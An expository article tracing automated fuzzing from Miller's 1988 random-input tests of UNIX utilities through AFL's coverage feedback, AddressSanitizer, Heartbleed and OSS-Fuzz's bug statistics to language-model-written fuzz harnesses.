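# Automated fuzzing as a precedent for AI bug discovery

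## How coverage-guided fuzzing finds and confirms a bug

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and checking for failures. Security engineers use it mainly to find vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit, for instance to read data without permission or run their own code on someone else's machine. The tool works without a description of what the program is for, and nobody has to look at anything until a run fails. Language-model agents now search code for the same kinds of flaws, and fuzzing is the longest of the few precedents for what happens when machines can both look for flaws and confirm them. How far the precedent applies to these agents depends largely on how fuzzing works, especially how it detects a bug.

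A memory-safety bug is an error in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Such bugs are common in C and C++ because these languages leave it to the programmer to stay within bounds. For example, if a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and copies in 150, the last 50 overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. In a logic bug, the program runs normally but does something its designers did not intend, such as skipping a permission check. Fuzzing has mostly been used to find memory-safety bugs, because a machine can recognise these without knowing what the designers intended.

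To fuzz a piece of code, an engineer first writes a harness, or fuzz target, which is a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. For example, a harness for a JPEG decoder in the Pigweed code repository has a function that takes a block of bytes and its length and passes the block to the decoder as an image file. It also catches the decoder's own error exit, so a malformed picture ends the run without counting as a failure. The fuzzer mutates inputs from a stored set called the corpus. Coverage is the record of which parts of the program an input caused to execute. The oracle is the automatic check for whether an input exposed a bug. It has to be more accurate than most of the other parts, because a useless input wastes only a fraction of a second of computing, while every false alarm wastes a person's time.

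### Random characters and UNIX utilities

Programmers were already testing programs with random input in the 1950s, when programs came on punch cards, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on a newer fuzzing method. The word "fuzz" and the study that later work traces back to came from Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who assigned the test as a project in his graduate operating-systems class in the fall of 1988. The idea arose when one of the study's authors was logged in to his workstation over a telephone line during rain, which put stray characters on the line that crashed basic system programs.

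Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX by feeding them random characters (on one of the seven, they tested only a single utility). Their paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990. They wrote one program to generate the characters and another to feed them to interactive utilities, such as text editors, that expect a terminal. The non-interactive utilities received twelve kinds of stream, which contained either printable characters only or all characters, with or without the zero byte, and were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bytes long. After each run, a script looked for a core file, the memory dump that UNIX writes when a program crashes. A utility failed if it left a core file or hung, and passed otherwise, regardless of what it printed.

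The share of utilities that failed ranged from 24.5% on IBM's AIX (12 of 49) to 33.3% on Hewlett-Packard machines (25 of 75). AIX was as prone to these errors as the other systems, even though it had gone through commercial product testing. The utilities that failed included vi and emacs, then the most popular screen editors. One of the most common causes was a loop that copied characters into an array without checking where the array ended. The file-transfer program ftp and the remote-login program telnet crashed because they used an input routine called gets(), which cannot check the length of its input. The same routine had been one of the main ways the Internet worm entered machines.

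The experiment's crude oracle was useful because it needs no specification of correct behaviour, so the same script could test an editor, a compiler and an equation formatter. Thirty years later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the exercise with updated versions of the same tools. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, they reported failure rates of 12% on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The earlier Linux and macOS rates were 9% and 7%, according to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text. The simplest form of fuzzing could still find bugs years after much better fuzzing tools had become free for anyone to use.

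### AFL

Most programs first check the form of their input, and purely random input seldom passes that check, so it rarely tests the rest of the program. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, addresses this with coverage-guided fuzzing. It keeps an input for further mutation when that input makes the program execute code not reached before. *Technical Details*, which AFL's successor, AFL++, still hosts but marks as outdated, describes the original tool's mechanism.

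The work begins when the engineer compiles the program. AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point, that is, every place where execution can go more than one way, and gives each point a random number. During a run the inserted code combines the number of the current point with that of the point before it, and adds one to a counter in a table of 64 kilobytes, or 65,536 one-byte counters. Each counter therefore stands for an edge, a step from one place in the program to another. The position in the table is

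index = current XOR (previous >> 1)

where XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and ">> 1" shifts a number one place to the right and drops its last digit.

The shift preserves the direction of a step between branch points and keeps tight loops distinct from one another. Take two branch points numbered A = 0110 and B = 1011. The step from A to B maps to 1011 XOR 0011 = 1000, and the step from B to A maps to 0110 XOR 0101 = 0011. Without the shift, both would map to 1101, and every tight loop from a point back to itself would map to zero. Zalewski (2014) posted an earlier version of the code for AFL's users, in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, that lacked the shift.

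Counting edges, the transitions between blocks of code, distinguishes runs that a simpler list of visited blocks would not. A run through A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but share only the edge from A to B. Zalewski argues that this difference matters because vulnerabilities have more to do with unexpected transitions than with reaching a new block. The fuzzer keeps its counts in a small table, so two edges sometimes fall on the same counter. This affects about 1.5% of edges in a program with 2,000 branch points, about 7% in one with 10,000, and about 30% in one with 50,000. The table's small size lets the fuzzer compare a whole run with everything it has seen before in microseconds.

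AFL also tracks roughly how often each edge was taken. It sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It therefore detects when a block runs twice instead of once, but ignores a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47. If a run produces an edge that no earlier run produced, or moves a known edge into a bucket not seen for that edge before, the fuzzer adds the input to its queue, which is AFL's name for the working corpus. Otherwise it discards the input, even if the overall order of steps was unique, because keeping such inputs would fill the queue with rearrangements of the same steps.

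In each turn of the loop, the fuzzer takes an input from the queue and trims it by deleting blocks of data whose removal doesn't change the coverage. It does this because the program processes short files faster and a mutation is more likely to hit something important in them. It then makes a fixed series of changes, flipping bits one after another, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest integer the machine can hold. Next it makes random changes, several at a time, including insertions and deletions, and finally it splices together parts of two stored inputs. The fuzzer runs the program on every variant under a strict time limit and applies the rule for keeping inputs. It stores variants that crash the program separately for a person to inspect.

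For most programs, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. AFL periodically picks a smaller subset that still covers every edge seen so far, preferring short files that the program processes quickly. This subset is usually five to ten times smaller than the full queue, and AFL spends most of its effort on it.

Zalewski measured how much the feedback helps on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes ("diffs") to text files. He started from a dummy text file and gave the fuzzer progressively more information across the runs. Two runs were blind, meaning the fuzzer got no feedback, and the longer of these ran for about as many execution cycles as the guided runs.

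| Guidance | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed file alone | 156 | 163 | none |
| Blind, one round | 182 | 205 | first 2 bytes of one diff format |
| Blind, long run | 228 | 265 | first 4 bytes of another diff format |
| Block coverage | 855 | 1,130 | almost valid diff |
| Edge coverage | 1,452 | 2,070 | valid diff with one chunk |
| Edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | valid diff with four chunks |

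The full method reached nearly eight times as many blocks as the long blind run. Zalewski, the tool's author, measured this on only one program, and the gap depends on the starting input. In a second experiment, he began with a valid diff and allowed only simple sequential changes, such as bit flips. Blind fuzzing then reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452, about a third more. AFL found one crash and blind fuzzing found none, too few to support a conclusion. Feedback seems to help most when the fuzzer starts without good examples of valid input.

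In his best-known demonstration, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski took that situation to its extreme. He gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello", with no information about image formats, and used it to fuzz djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. djpeg rejected the file. Within about a millisecond AFL had tried a variant whose first byte was 255, the value that starts every JPEG file. djpeg rejected that too, but it executed slightly different code in doing so, so AFL kept the variant. AFL soon found the correct second byte, and the error message changed to say that the file contained no image. After several hundred generations, several hundred million runs and about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid image, a blank grey rectangle 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. It then used this image as a seed and quickly produced more varied ones.

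### A four-byte keyword

The JPEG result depended on how djpeg checks its input. To see how much this matters, suppose a program crashes if and only if its input starts with a certain four-byte keyword. Four bytes can take 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) values, so a blind fuzzer that picks all four at random needs that many tries on average, which takes about fifty days at a thousand runs a second.

Now suppose the program compares the keyword byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, and each try replaces one randomly chosen byte of the four with a random value. A try gets the first byte right if it picks the right position (one chance in four) and the right value (one in 256), so getting it right takes 1,024 tries on average. The program then reaches the second comparison, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the input. From there, each remaining byte takes another 1,024 tries on average,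 for a total of 4,096 tries, or about four seconds. A keyword of n bytes takes an average of 256ⁿ tries without feedback and 256 × n² with it, so the advantage grows rapidly with length.

The figure assumes that the fuzzer always works on the input it found most recently. If it instead chose evenly among all the inputs in its queue, it would need 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 tries, which is not an important difference.

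Suppose instead that the program treats the four bytes as a single 32-bit number and compares it with the keyword in one instruction, as compiled code often does. An input with three correct bytes then takes the same edge as an input with none, so the fuzzer discards it. The fuzzer has to guess all four bytes at once, which again takes about 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that only ever changed one byte of its seed would never find the keyword.

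Zalewski pointed out this limitation in the JPEG post. His example was a program that compares part of its input with a fourteen-character password in one step, and he expected AFL to be much less successful at generating PNG images or non-trivial HTML pages from scratch. One remedy in AFL was a dictionary, a user-supplied list of words that the format uses. The fuzzer combines these words at random and keeps the combinations that reach new code. Zalewski reported that this was enough to rebuild much of the grammar of languages such as SQL and JavaScript. AFL could also identify such words by itself, but only if they already appeared in some input.

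Later tools handle the comparison directly. AFL++ maintains two features that do this, according to its change log. Comparison splitting makes the compiler rewrite a wide comparison as a series of narrow ones, so the fuzzer can again match the keyword one byte at a time, with the same 4,096 tries. Comparison logging records the two values in each comparison while the program runs. If the program compared "hell", from the input, with some other four bytes, the fuzzer finds "hell" in the input, replaces it with those bytes and runs the program again. Finding the keyword then takes only a handful of tries. This fails where the program first hashes or decrypts its input, because the logged value no longer appears in the file.

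Even with these additions, the feedback shows only that an input reached new code, not what that code is for or whether a mistake there would matter. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the core limitation of coverage-guided fuzzing as "adaptivity without semantic grounding".

### AddressSanitizer

Running faulty code helps a fuzzer little unless something detects the fault. When a program writes a few bytes past the end of a buffer, the bytes may land in unused memory, or change a value that the program reads only much later. Miller's team had already run into this in two of the utilities they crashed, where a bad pointer had overwritten other data and no one could predict when such an error would show up. Reading past the end of a buffer is even harder to notice. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, leaked memory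 to attackers without crashing the server. An oracle that relies on the operating system killing the program will miss many errors of this type.

Sanitizers fill the gap with checks, compiled into a program, that stop it with a report when a defined kind of error occurs. Different sanitizers cover different kinds of error, and the most widely used, AddressSanitizer, covers memory errors. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues built it at Google and described it in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) highlights two building blocks, shadow memory and red zones. AddressSanitizer also delays the reuse of freed memory, which catches the errors those two would miss.

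Shadow memory is a separate region in which each byte describes the state of eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none. Before every read or write, the inserted code finds the shadow byte by dividing the address by eight and adding a fixed offset, which takes very little time. If the access is not allowed, the code stops the program.

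AddressSanitizer places strips of forbidden memory, called red zones, around every object. It also keeps one shadow byte for each group of eight bytes, recording which of them the program may use. If a program allocates 13 bytes, the shadow byte for the first eight is 0, which means all eight are usable. The shadow byte for the next group is 5, which means only the first five are usable, and those for the red zone beyond are negative. If the program then writes to the fourteenth byte, which is the sixth in the second group, AddressSanitizer ends the run, whereas an ordinary build would continue.

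Delaying the reuse of freed memory helps AddressSanitizer detect use-after-free errors, in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it. Without the delay, the memory might soon be allocated to another object, and the stale access would look valid. AddressSanitizer marks the freed region as off-limits and holds it in a quarantine, 256 megabytes by default, before the program can reuse it.

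On a standard set of benchmark programs, AddressSanitizer's checks slowed execution by 73% on average and raised memory use to 3.4 times the original. Serebryany and colleagues measured this with the quarantine switched off and without recording where each allocation happened, so the overhead is probably somewhat higher in everyday use. At a 73% slowdown, a fuzzer gets through about 58 inputs in the time it would otherwise need for 100. Older tools, such as Valgrind, slowed the same benchmarks by a factor of ten or twenty, although they look for a partly different set of errors. The difference matters a great deal because fuzzing depends on running many inputs. Engineers ran AddressSanitizer on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, both with their existing tests and under fuzzing. In the first ten months, it found over 300 previously unknown bugs, 210 of them uses of freed memory.

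AddressSanitizer's reports are reliable because they cover only memory accesses that the program tried to make during a real run. A tool that predicts errors from source code can be wrong about whether the predicted situation ever arises. An early sample report, in slides from LLVM (2011), the compiler project that includes AddressSanitizer, lists the type of error (a use of freed heap memory), the address involved and the instruction responsible. The fuzzer has saved the input, so a developer can run the same build on the same file and usually see the same report. The result may differ if it depends on timing, for instance when two threads compete for the same memory.

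The tool is nearly free of false positives. Serebryany and colleagues say it has none, but they also describe some they had to remove. One compiler optimisation merged two small legitimate reads into a wider read that crossed the edge of an object, so they restricted it. A few low-level functions deliberately read memory in ways the tool would flag, and these need a label that exempts them, which Chromium needed once.

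The checks can miss real bugs. An access far enough past the end of an object can skip the red zone and land inside another valid object, where the check does not detect it. Writing to position 500 of a 100-byte array may do this. The checks also miss a use of freed memory if the program has since allocated and freed so much that the memory has left the quarantine. Code compiled without the checks, such as a closed-source library, runs largely unmonitored.

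### What a crash proves

A sanitizer report and its input together establish that an error of the reported kind occurred at the reported place when this build of the program ran on that input. Anyone can check this by running the program on the input again, without trusting the fuzzer or understanding how it found the input.

Confirming an error does not show whether an attacker could exploit it. Reading one byte too many may reveal nothing of value, whereas a write whose position and content both come from the input may let an attacker take over the program. The two can look much alike in a report. AFL has a mode meant to help people tell them apart, which mutates a crashing input and keeps only the variants that still crash. These variants give some idea of how much control the fault could give an attacker, but a person still has to judge whether it is exploitable.

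A crash also doesn't show that an attacker can reach the faulty code. The harness calls a function directly, but in the finished product an earlier step may shorten or reject the input. The danger also depends on who supplies the input. Miller's team crashed cb, a utility that formats C programs, but a user who crashes it with their own garbled file harms nobody. The Internet worm had exploited the same failure to check length in a program that took requests from the network.

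A fuzzer can record more crashes than there are bugs, because a single error can crash a program along many different paths. AFL counts a crash as new if its run contains an edge that no earlier crash had, or lacks an edge that all earlier crashes shared. This rule inflates the count early on. The effect lessens later, but the rule still can't identify causes because it only compares paths.

A fuzzing run is hardest to interpret when it has stopped finding bugs. Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a program they had tested. Measuring coverage does not remove this difficulty. The fuzzer may never have reached the faulty code, or it may have reached it only with harmless values. AFL puts all execution counts of 128 or more in one bucket, so once a loop has copied 130 bytes, AFL does not treat an input that makes it copy 200 as new, even if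 the buffer holds only 150. The fuzzer may also have triggered a fault that the oracle had no rule against, as when a program skips a permission check, returns the requested file and exits normally.

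## OSS-Fuzz and continuous fuzzing of open-source software

The Heartbleed bug had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years when it became public on 7 April 2014. Web servers use OpenSSL for TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. An optional part of TLS lets one side send a short message together with its length, and the other side sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and get back whatever was next to them in the server's memory. In the worst case, this included the server's private keys.

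AFL and AddressSanitizer, which detects out-of-bounds reads like Heartbleed's, were both freely available when the bug was disclosed. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) discussed why nobody had found it earlier and which techniques might have caught it. In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, published a year after the disclosure, Böck (2015) tested the two tools on the bug.

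At that time AFL could only feed files to a program, but a TLS connection is an exchange of messages over a network. So Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL, a client and a server, set up a connection by passing buffers to each other. The program saved each message as a file and let him replace any message with a file of his own. He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AFL and AddressSanitizer, and let AFL mutate the first message. After about six hours on his test machine, AFL recorded its first crash. AddressSanitizer reported a 32,768-byte read past the end of a 17,736-byte buffer, in the function that handles heartbeat messages. Kostya Serebryany of Google, who had helped build AddressSanitizer, repeated the result with his own fuzzer in less time.

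Böck concluded, with some reservations, that fuzzing could have found Heartbleed. He had tried not to use what he knew about the bug, but he knew it was there. Hardly anyone had heard of AFL in April 2014, and he had failed to make an earlier version work with AddressSanitizer, so AFL probably could not have found the bug easily at the time. Zalewski (2015) was also cautious about the result, writing on a security mailing list that people who set out to "discover" a known bug almost inevitably tune their set-up towards it. He suggested asking whether anyone would have thought of running this tool on this code in this way beforehand and, if so, why nobody had.

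The security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed before its disclosure, using a fuzzer it had built specifically for the TLS protocol. Neel Mehta at Google found the bug independently. Fuzzing could have found it earlier, but for two years nobody had fuzzed the part of OpenSSL that contained it.

After Heartbleed, several large technology companies formed the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund important open-source software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Announces 'Fuzz Testing' Project For Open Source Software*. Google worked with the initiative on OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for such software, and launched it on 1 December 2016. In the 2017 conference talk *OSS-Fuzz*, Serebryany named Heartbleed as the reason for starting the service. OSS-Fuzz made fuzzing routine, so a fuzzer can run on code that nobody suspects of having a bug, though someone still has to write a harness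 that reaches that code.

### From harness to verified fix

OSS-Fuzz accepts projects that have many users or that matter to the world's IT infrastructure. A maintainer or an outside volunteer writes one or more harnesses. They also supply a file with contact addresses, a recipe for the build environment and a build script, as *Integrating fuzzing into your open source project with OSS-Fuzz* explains. The service keeps rebuilding the project from its current source code, with sanitizers compiled in.

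It passes these builds to ClusterFuzz, a system that Google had developed over eight years to fuzz its browser, Chrome. Arya, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz*, wrote that it ran on over 25,000 processor cores. ClusterFuzz runs several coverage-guided fuzzers, including AFL, and automates much of the work that would otherwise follow a crash. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the steps:

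1. ClusterFuzz checks whether the crash duplicates a bug it has already found.
2. It shrinks the input to a smaller one that still triggers the bug.
3. It searches for the change to the code that introduced the bug, by a method called bisection.
4. If the bug is new, it files a report that only the project's members can see.
5. It periodically runs the saved input on newer builds and, once the bug no longer appears, marks it as fixed.

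ClusterFuzz uses bisection to find when a bug was introduced. It takes an older version that handles the input correctly and a newer one that fails, and tests a version midway between them. If that version fails too, the bug entered in the first half of the interval; otherwise, it entered in the second. ClusterFuzz then repeats the test on that half, and ten tests narrow about a thousand versions down to one. The developer receives the sanitizer's report, an input that reproduces the error, and a short list of changes that could have caused it.

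The report stays private at first because an attacker could use it as well. According to Google's *FAQ*, OSS-Fuzz runs its own issue tracker because the one on GitHub, where many of the projects keep their code, lacked the necessary access control. The developers have 90 days to fix the bug before the report becomes public. Google's *Bug disclosure guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a release with the patch. If they fix the bug early, the report becomes public 30 days after the patch or at the original deadline, whichever comes first, according to Ding and Le Goues.

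Report number 20,000, for example, concerned binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled programs. The bug was an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. ClusterFuzz traced it to changes made between 17 and 19 December 2019, reported it on 10 January 2020, and confirmed the fix a day later. The report became public on 10 February. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes a faster case, a buffer overflow in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. The fuzzer found the bug a few hours after the change that caused it. Within the day, the maintainer fixed it and OSS-Fuzz automatically confirmed the fix.

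The automatic confirmation shows only that the saved input no longer triggers the error, so a patch that blocks this input without fixing the underlying mistake would also pass. However, the fuzzer keeps running on the patched code and may well find another way to trigger the same mistake.

### Counting bugs and vulnerabilities

OSS-Fuzz found 150 bugs in a trial before its launch. After five months of operation, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects and had grown from about 4 trillion test inputs a week to 10 trillion a day. The front page of the service's code repository, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, gives the total for May 2025. An older copy of that page gives the total for January 2021, and Ecosyste.ms' *pysecsan*, an index entry for the same repository, gives the total for August 2023.

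| Date | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 150 | not stated | "several" |
| May 2017 | over 1,000 | 264 | 47 |
| February 2019 | over 11,000 | not stated | over 160 |
| January 2021 | over 25,000 | not stated | 375 |
| August 2023 | over 36,000 | over 10,000 | 1,000 |
| May 2025 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 | 1,000 |

The May 2025 figures appear to be the latest exact count. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the July 2026 announcement of automatic patches for the service's findings, gives only a rough figure of "tens of thousands of bugs".

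The rows are not strictly comparable, because the early ones count bugs found and the last two count bugs that the service "helped identify and fix". The number of reports is considerably higher than these bug counts. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) collected 72,660 reports from the tracker for *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, of which 56,173 had the status "Fixed".

The vulnerability column is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues called their 264 cases "potential" security vulnerabilities, and OSS-Fuzz assigns the security label largely by type of error. OSS-Fuzz's *Bug fixing guidance* lists buffer overflows and uses of freed memory as security issues, but adds that their true severity depends on the project's threat model, meaning who might attack it and how. A bug can therefore be counted as a vulnerability without anyone showing that an attacker could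 exploit it. In 2017, about a quarter of the bugs were counted as vulnerabilities. The later wording doesn't make clear whether the 50,000 bugs include the 13,000 vulnerabilities. If they do, vulnerabilities still make up about a quarter of the bugs.

Counting CVEs, the entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities that many security tools rely on, gives a much lower figure. Ding and Le Goues found CVEs for only 98 of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs they examined, and 80 of the 98 involved dangerous reads or writes of memory. This surely understates the number of real vulnerabilities, because the search could only find entries that link to an OSS-Fuzz report, and developers may not know about CVEs or want to go through the process of requesting one. Even so, anyone who tracked open-source vulnerabilities through the CVE list would have missed nearly everything the service found in its first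 four years.

### Types of bug, detection and repair

Ding and Le Goues covered bug reports from 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. Most of the bugs were less serious than Heartbleed. About 52% mainly threatened availability, meaning an attacker could at most crash or stall the program. These included runs that never finished, runs that used up all available memory, and attempts to use a pointer that pointed nowhere. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic or arithmetic, such as integer overflows and failed assertions (conditions the programmer had declared must always hold). Reads that could leak confidential data, as in Heartbleed, made up 14%. Writes past the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run their own code, made up 2%, or 438 bugs.

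For bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, the median time from introduction to detection was 5 days, and the median from detection to a verified fix was 5.3 days. Ding and Le Goues cite earlier work in which the median vulnerability survived for 438 days between introduction and repair, and the median buffer overflow for 781 days. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the OSS-Fuzz median covers only bugs that the fuzzer found, so a bug it has missed for ten years does not raise it. Bugs that were already in the code when a project joined may also look younger than they are if bisection cannot go back beyond the first build. The 5-day median is best read as how quickly continuous fuzzing catches new bugs that it is able to catch.

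Some types of bug took longer to detect. The median for timeouts was 32 days, excluding bugs that were hard to reproduce or constantly recurred. Ding and Le Goues suggest this is because coverage often does not register how many times a loop has run, so the fuzzer gets little guidance towards inputs that make the program run for a long time. AFL has this weakness because it groups execution counts into broad buckets.

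About one in ten of the bugs that developers fixed took more than 90 days to repair. Ding and Le Goues describe the repair times as exponentially distributed, but that doesn't fit these slow repairs. An exponential distribution that halves the number of open bugs every 5.3 days would leave only about one in 130,000 open after 90 days. A further 22% of all the bugs in the sample had no verified fix when Ding and Le Goues collected the data, and half of these had been open for more than 437 days.

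ClusterFuzz usually ignores a failure it cannot reproduce, but reports it if it occurs very often. These flaky bugs made up 13% of the sample, and developers left 86% of them unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs. Some flaky reports may not have described real faults, for instance when a test machine was briefly short of memory. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the value of a fuzzer's report comes from having an input that reproduces the bug.

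When a program keeps crashing on the same bug, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond it. About 11% of the bugs that ClusterFuzz checked for this problem were blocking the fuzzer. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these bugs, compared with 4 days for others. An attacker with a fuzzer would also find such a bug early, since it is by definition easy to trigger.

### Old bugs and new ones

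The totals mix bugs that were already in a project when it joined with bugs that developers introduced later. Separating them is important because the old bugs can run out, but developers will keep introducing new ones as long as they change the code.

Shirai and colleagues examined this with data from 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage measurements. They counted about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, normally one per project per day. For each position in the sequence they calculated the share of projects in which the session found a bug:

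R(i) = projects that found a bug in their i-th session / projects that ran an i-th session

The rate was 36% in the first session and 20% in the second. It first fell below 5% in the 26th session, at 4.9%, then stayed around a median of 2.19%, declining only slightly over more than two thousand sessions. One would expect a high initial rate if projects joined with old bugs, many of them easy to reach.

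At one session a day, the later rate of 2.19% gives a typical project about eight sessions a year that find a bug (365 × 0.0219). The first 25 sessions give at least 1.7 (0.36 + 0.20 + 23 × 0.05), so over several years most of the sessions that find something come after those 25. This comparison counts sessions with at least one bug, and a first session may well find many, so it understates how much the early sessions contribute. Late discoveries also include old bugs, because a fuzzer can take years to reach one.

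According to Shirai and colleagues, Zhu and Böhme found in 2021 that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found. This suggests that OSS-Fuzz has mostly caught regressions rather than long-standing bugs. The short median time to detection is consistent with this, since a service that mainly found old bugs would find few of them within a week of their introduction.

Changes in coverage are consistent with this. Shirai and colleagues matched 5,465 bug reports to coverage measurements of the same version of the code, and compared fuzzing sessions that found a bug with those that did not.

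| Lines covered | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decreased | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Coverage probably falls mainly when developers have changed a lot of code and the fuzzer has not yet found inputs that reach the new parts. The table may therefore reflect changes to the code as much as progress by the fuzzer. A new feature can both introduce a bug and alter the coverage, without either causing the other. The changes in coverage were also small, between −0.01% and 0.15% for the middle half of the bug-finding sessions. In a project of median size, 0.15% is about 22 lines.

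It is less clear that fuzzing a project for longer tests more of its code. When Shirai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the number of sessions within each project, the median was 0.006, which is practically no relationship. The median coverage across all projects did rise almost steadily with the number of sessions, with a correlation of 0.962 (1 would mean that it never fell). One reason may be that only the longest-standing projects have reached two thousand sessions, and these may simply be better tested. In some projects, coverage fell almost continuously. The encryption library mbedtls had a correlation of −0.99 because its code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer executed stayed nearly the same.

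### The work of writing harnesses

A project like mbedtls needs new or better harnesses, and more computing is unlikely to substitute for them. If no harness calls a function, directly or indirectly, the fuzzer can run for years without executing it. Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, studied the obstacles that make coverage level off and traced 61.7% of them to harness design.

Writing a good harness takes knowledge of the code. The developer has to choose functions that handle outside data, set up the state those functions expect, and turn arbitrary bytes into sensible arguments, while avoiding anything that makes runs slow or unrepeatable. For example, Böck's program for OpenSSL had to replace the network and supply a certificate. He also disabled the random number generator so that identical inputs would produce identical runs, although this made no noticeable difference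 to the time needed. Arnold (2015), replying to Zalewski, called the method clever but doubted that it would scale far beyond the opening exchange of a handful of protocols.

Chang and colleagues recognised that integration was often a lot of work for developers who might be maintaining a project in their spare time, so in 2017 Google offered $1,000 for adding a project to OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for an ideal integration. Part of the larger sum depended on writing efficient harnesses that covered more than 80% of the code, and another part on maintaining them as part of the project's regular testing. The payment for a first integration later rose to as much as $5,000, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*. Google had spent $600,000 in total when it expanded the programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*. Harnesses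 still need updating after integration because the code they test keeps changing.

### Harnesses written by language models

In August 2023, Google announced that it was using a language model to write harnesses. It divided the job into five steps: drafting a harness, fixing compilation errors, running it briefly and correcting obvious mistakes, running it for longer and triaging any crashes, and fixing the vulnerabilities. At first the model only drafted harnesses and fixed compilation errors. By November 2024, when Google published *Leveling Up Fuzzing*, the model could do every step except the last. People still reviewed the findings before they went to a project's maintainers, and SC Media reported that Google hoped to reduce the need for this review.

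Google attributed the progress to two changes. It gave the model more information about each project, such as function definitions and existing tests, which reduced guesswork. It also let the model test a harness and revise it based on the result, as a developer would.

The generated harnesses reached over 370,000 lines of code that OSS-Fuzz had not covered before, in 272 C and C++ projects. The gains averaged about 1,360 lines per project but were uneven. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses also exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, a small number compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix by then. But all 26 were in projects that had already gone through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing.

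One of them was in OpenSSL, the library that had prompted the creation of OSS-Fuzz and had been on it since 2017 at the latest. The Hacker News (2024) described the bug, CVE-2024-9143, as an out-of-bounds write that could crash an application or let an attacker run code, with a medium severity score of 4.3 out of 10. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out a month later. Google estimated that the bug had been there for two decades and thought that no existing harness written by a person could have found it. OSS-Fuzz had therefore missed the bug for at least seven years, although its sanitizers detect this kind of memory-safety bug.

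A second case shows that a fuzzer can cover a line of code and still miss a bug in it. In cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, a generated harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. The same lines can behave differently under different settings, and a harness usually tries only some of those settings.

The language model writes the harness that calls the code, while the fuzzer still generates the inputs and the sanitizer still detects errors. Most of the model's mistakes therefore only waste time. For example, a harness that never reaches the interesting code finds nothing. The exception is a harness that misuses a function, such as by passing it a 10-byte buffer and stating a length of 20. The function then reads past the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer correctly reports the error, but the fault lies in the harness. A person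 or a further check has to distinguish these cases from real bugs. Google did not say in its 2024 post how many crashes were of this type.

People make the same mistakes when they write harnesses. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* (2026) describes an audit of 586 harnesses in use on OSS-Fuzz. The audit checked whether each harness's own logic was correct, whether it called the code according to its rules, whether it respected the program's security boundaries, and whether it entered the code at a suitable place. The FuzzingBrain team proposed 53 corrections, about one for every eleven harnesses, and lists 45 of them as verified or merged. The audit also found two bugs in the tested projects. One was a 25-year-old bug that could make OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, read past the end of a buffer.

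The team then used the same criteria to generate new harnesses for Chromium. Over two weeks, it produced 472 and reported 30 vulnerabilities to the browser's developers. That is a large number for a browser that Google has fuzzed at scale for well over a decade. But the figure comes from the team itself, and some of the reports may turn out to be duplicates or have no security relevance.

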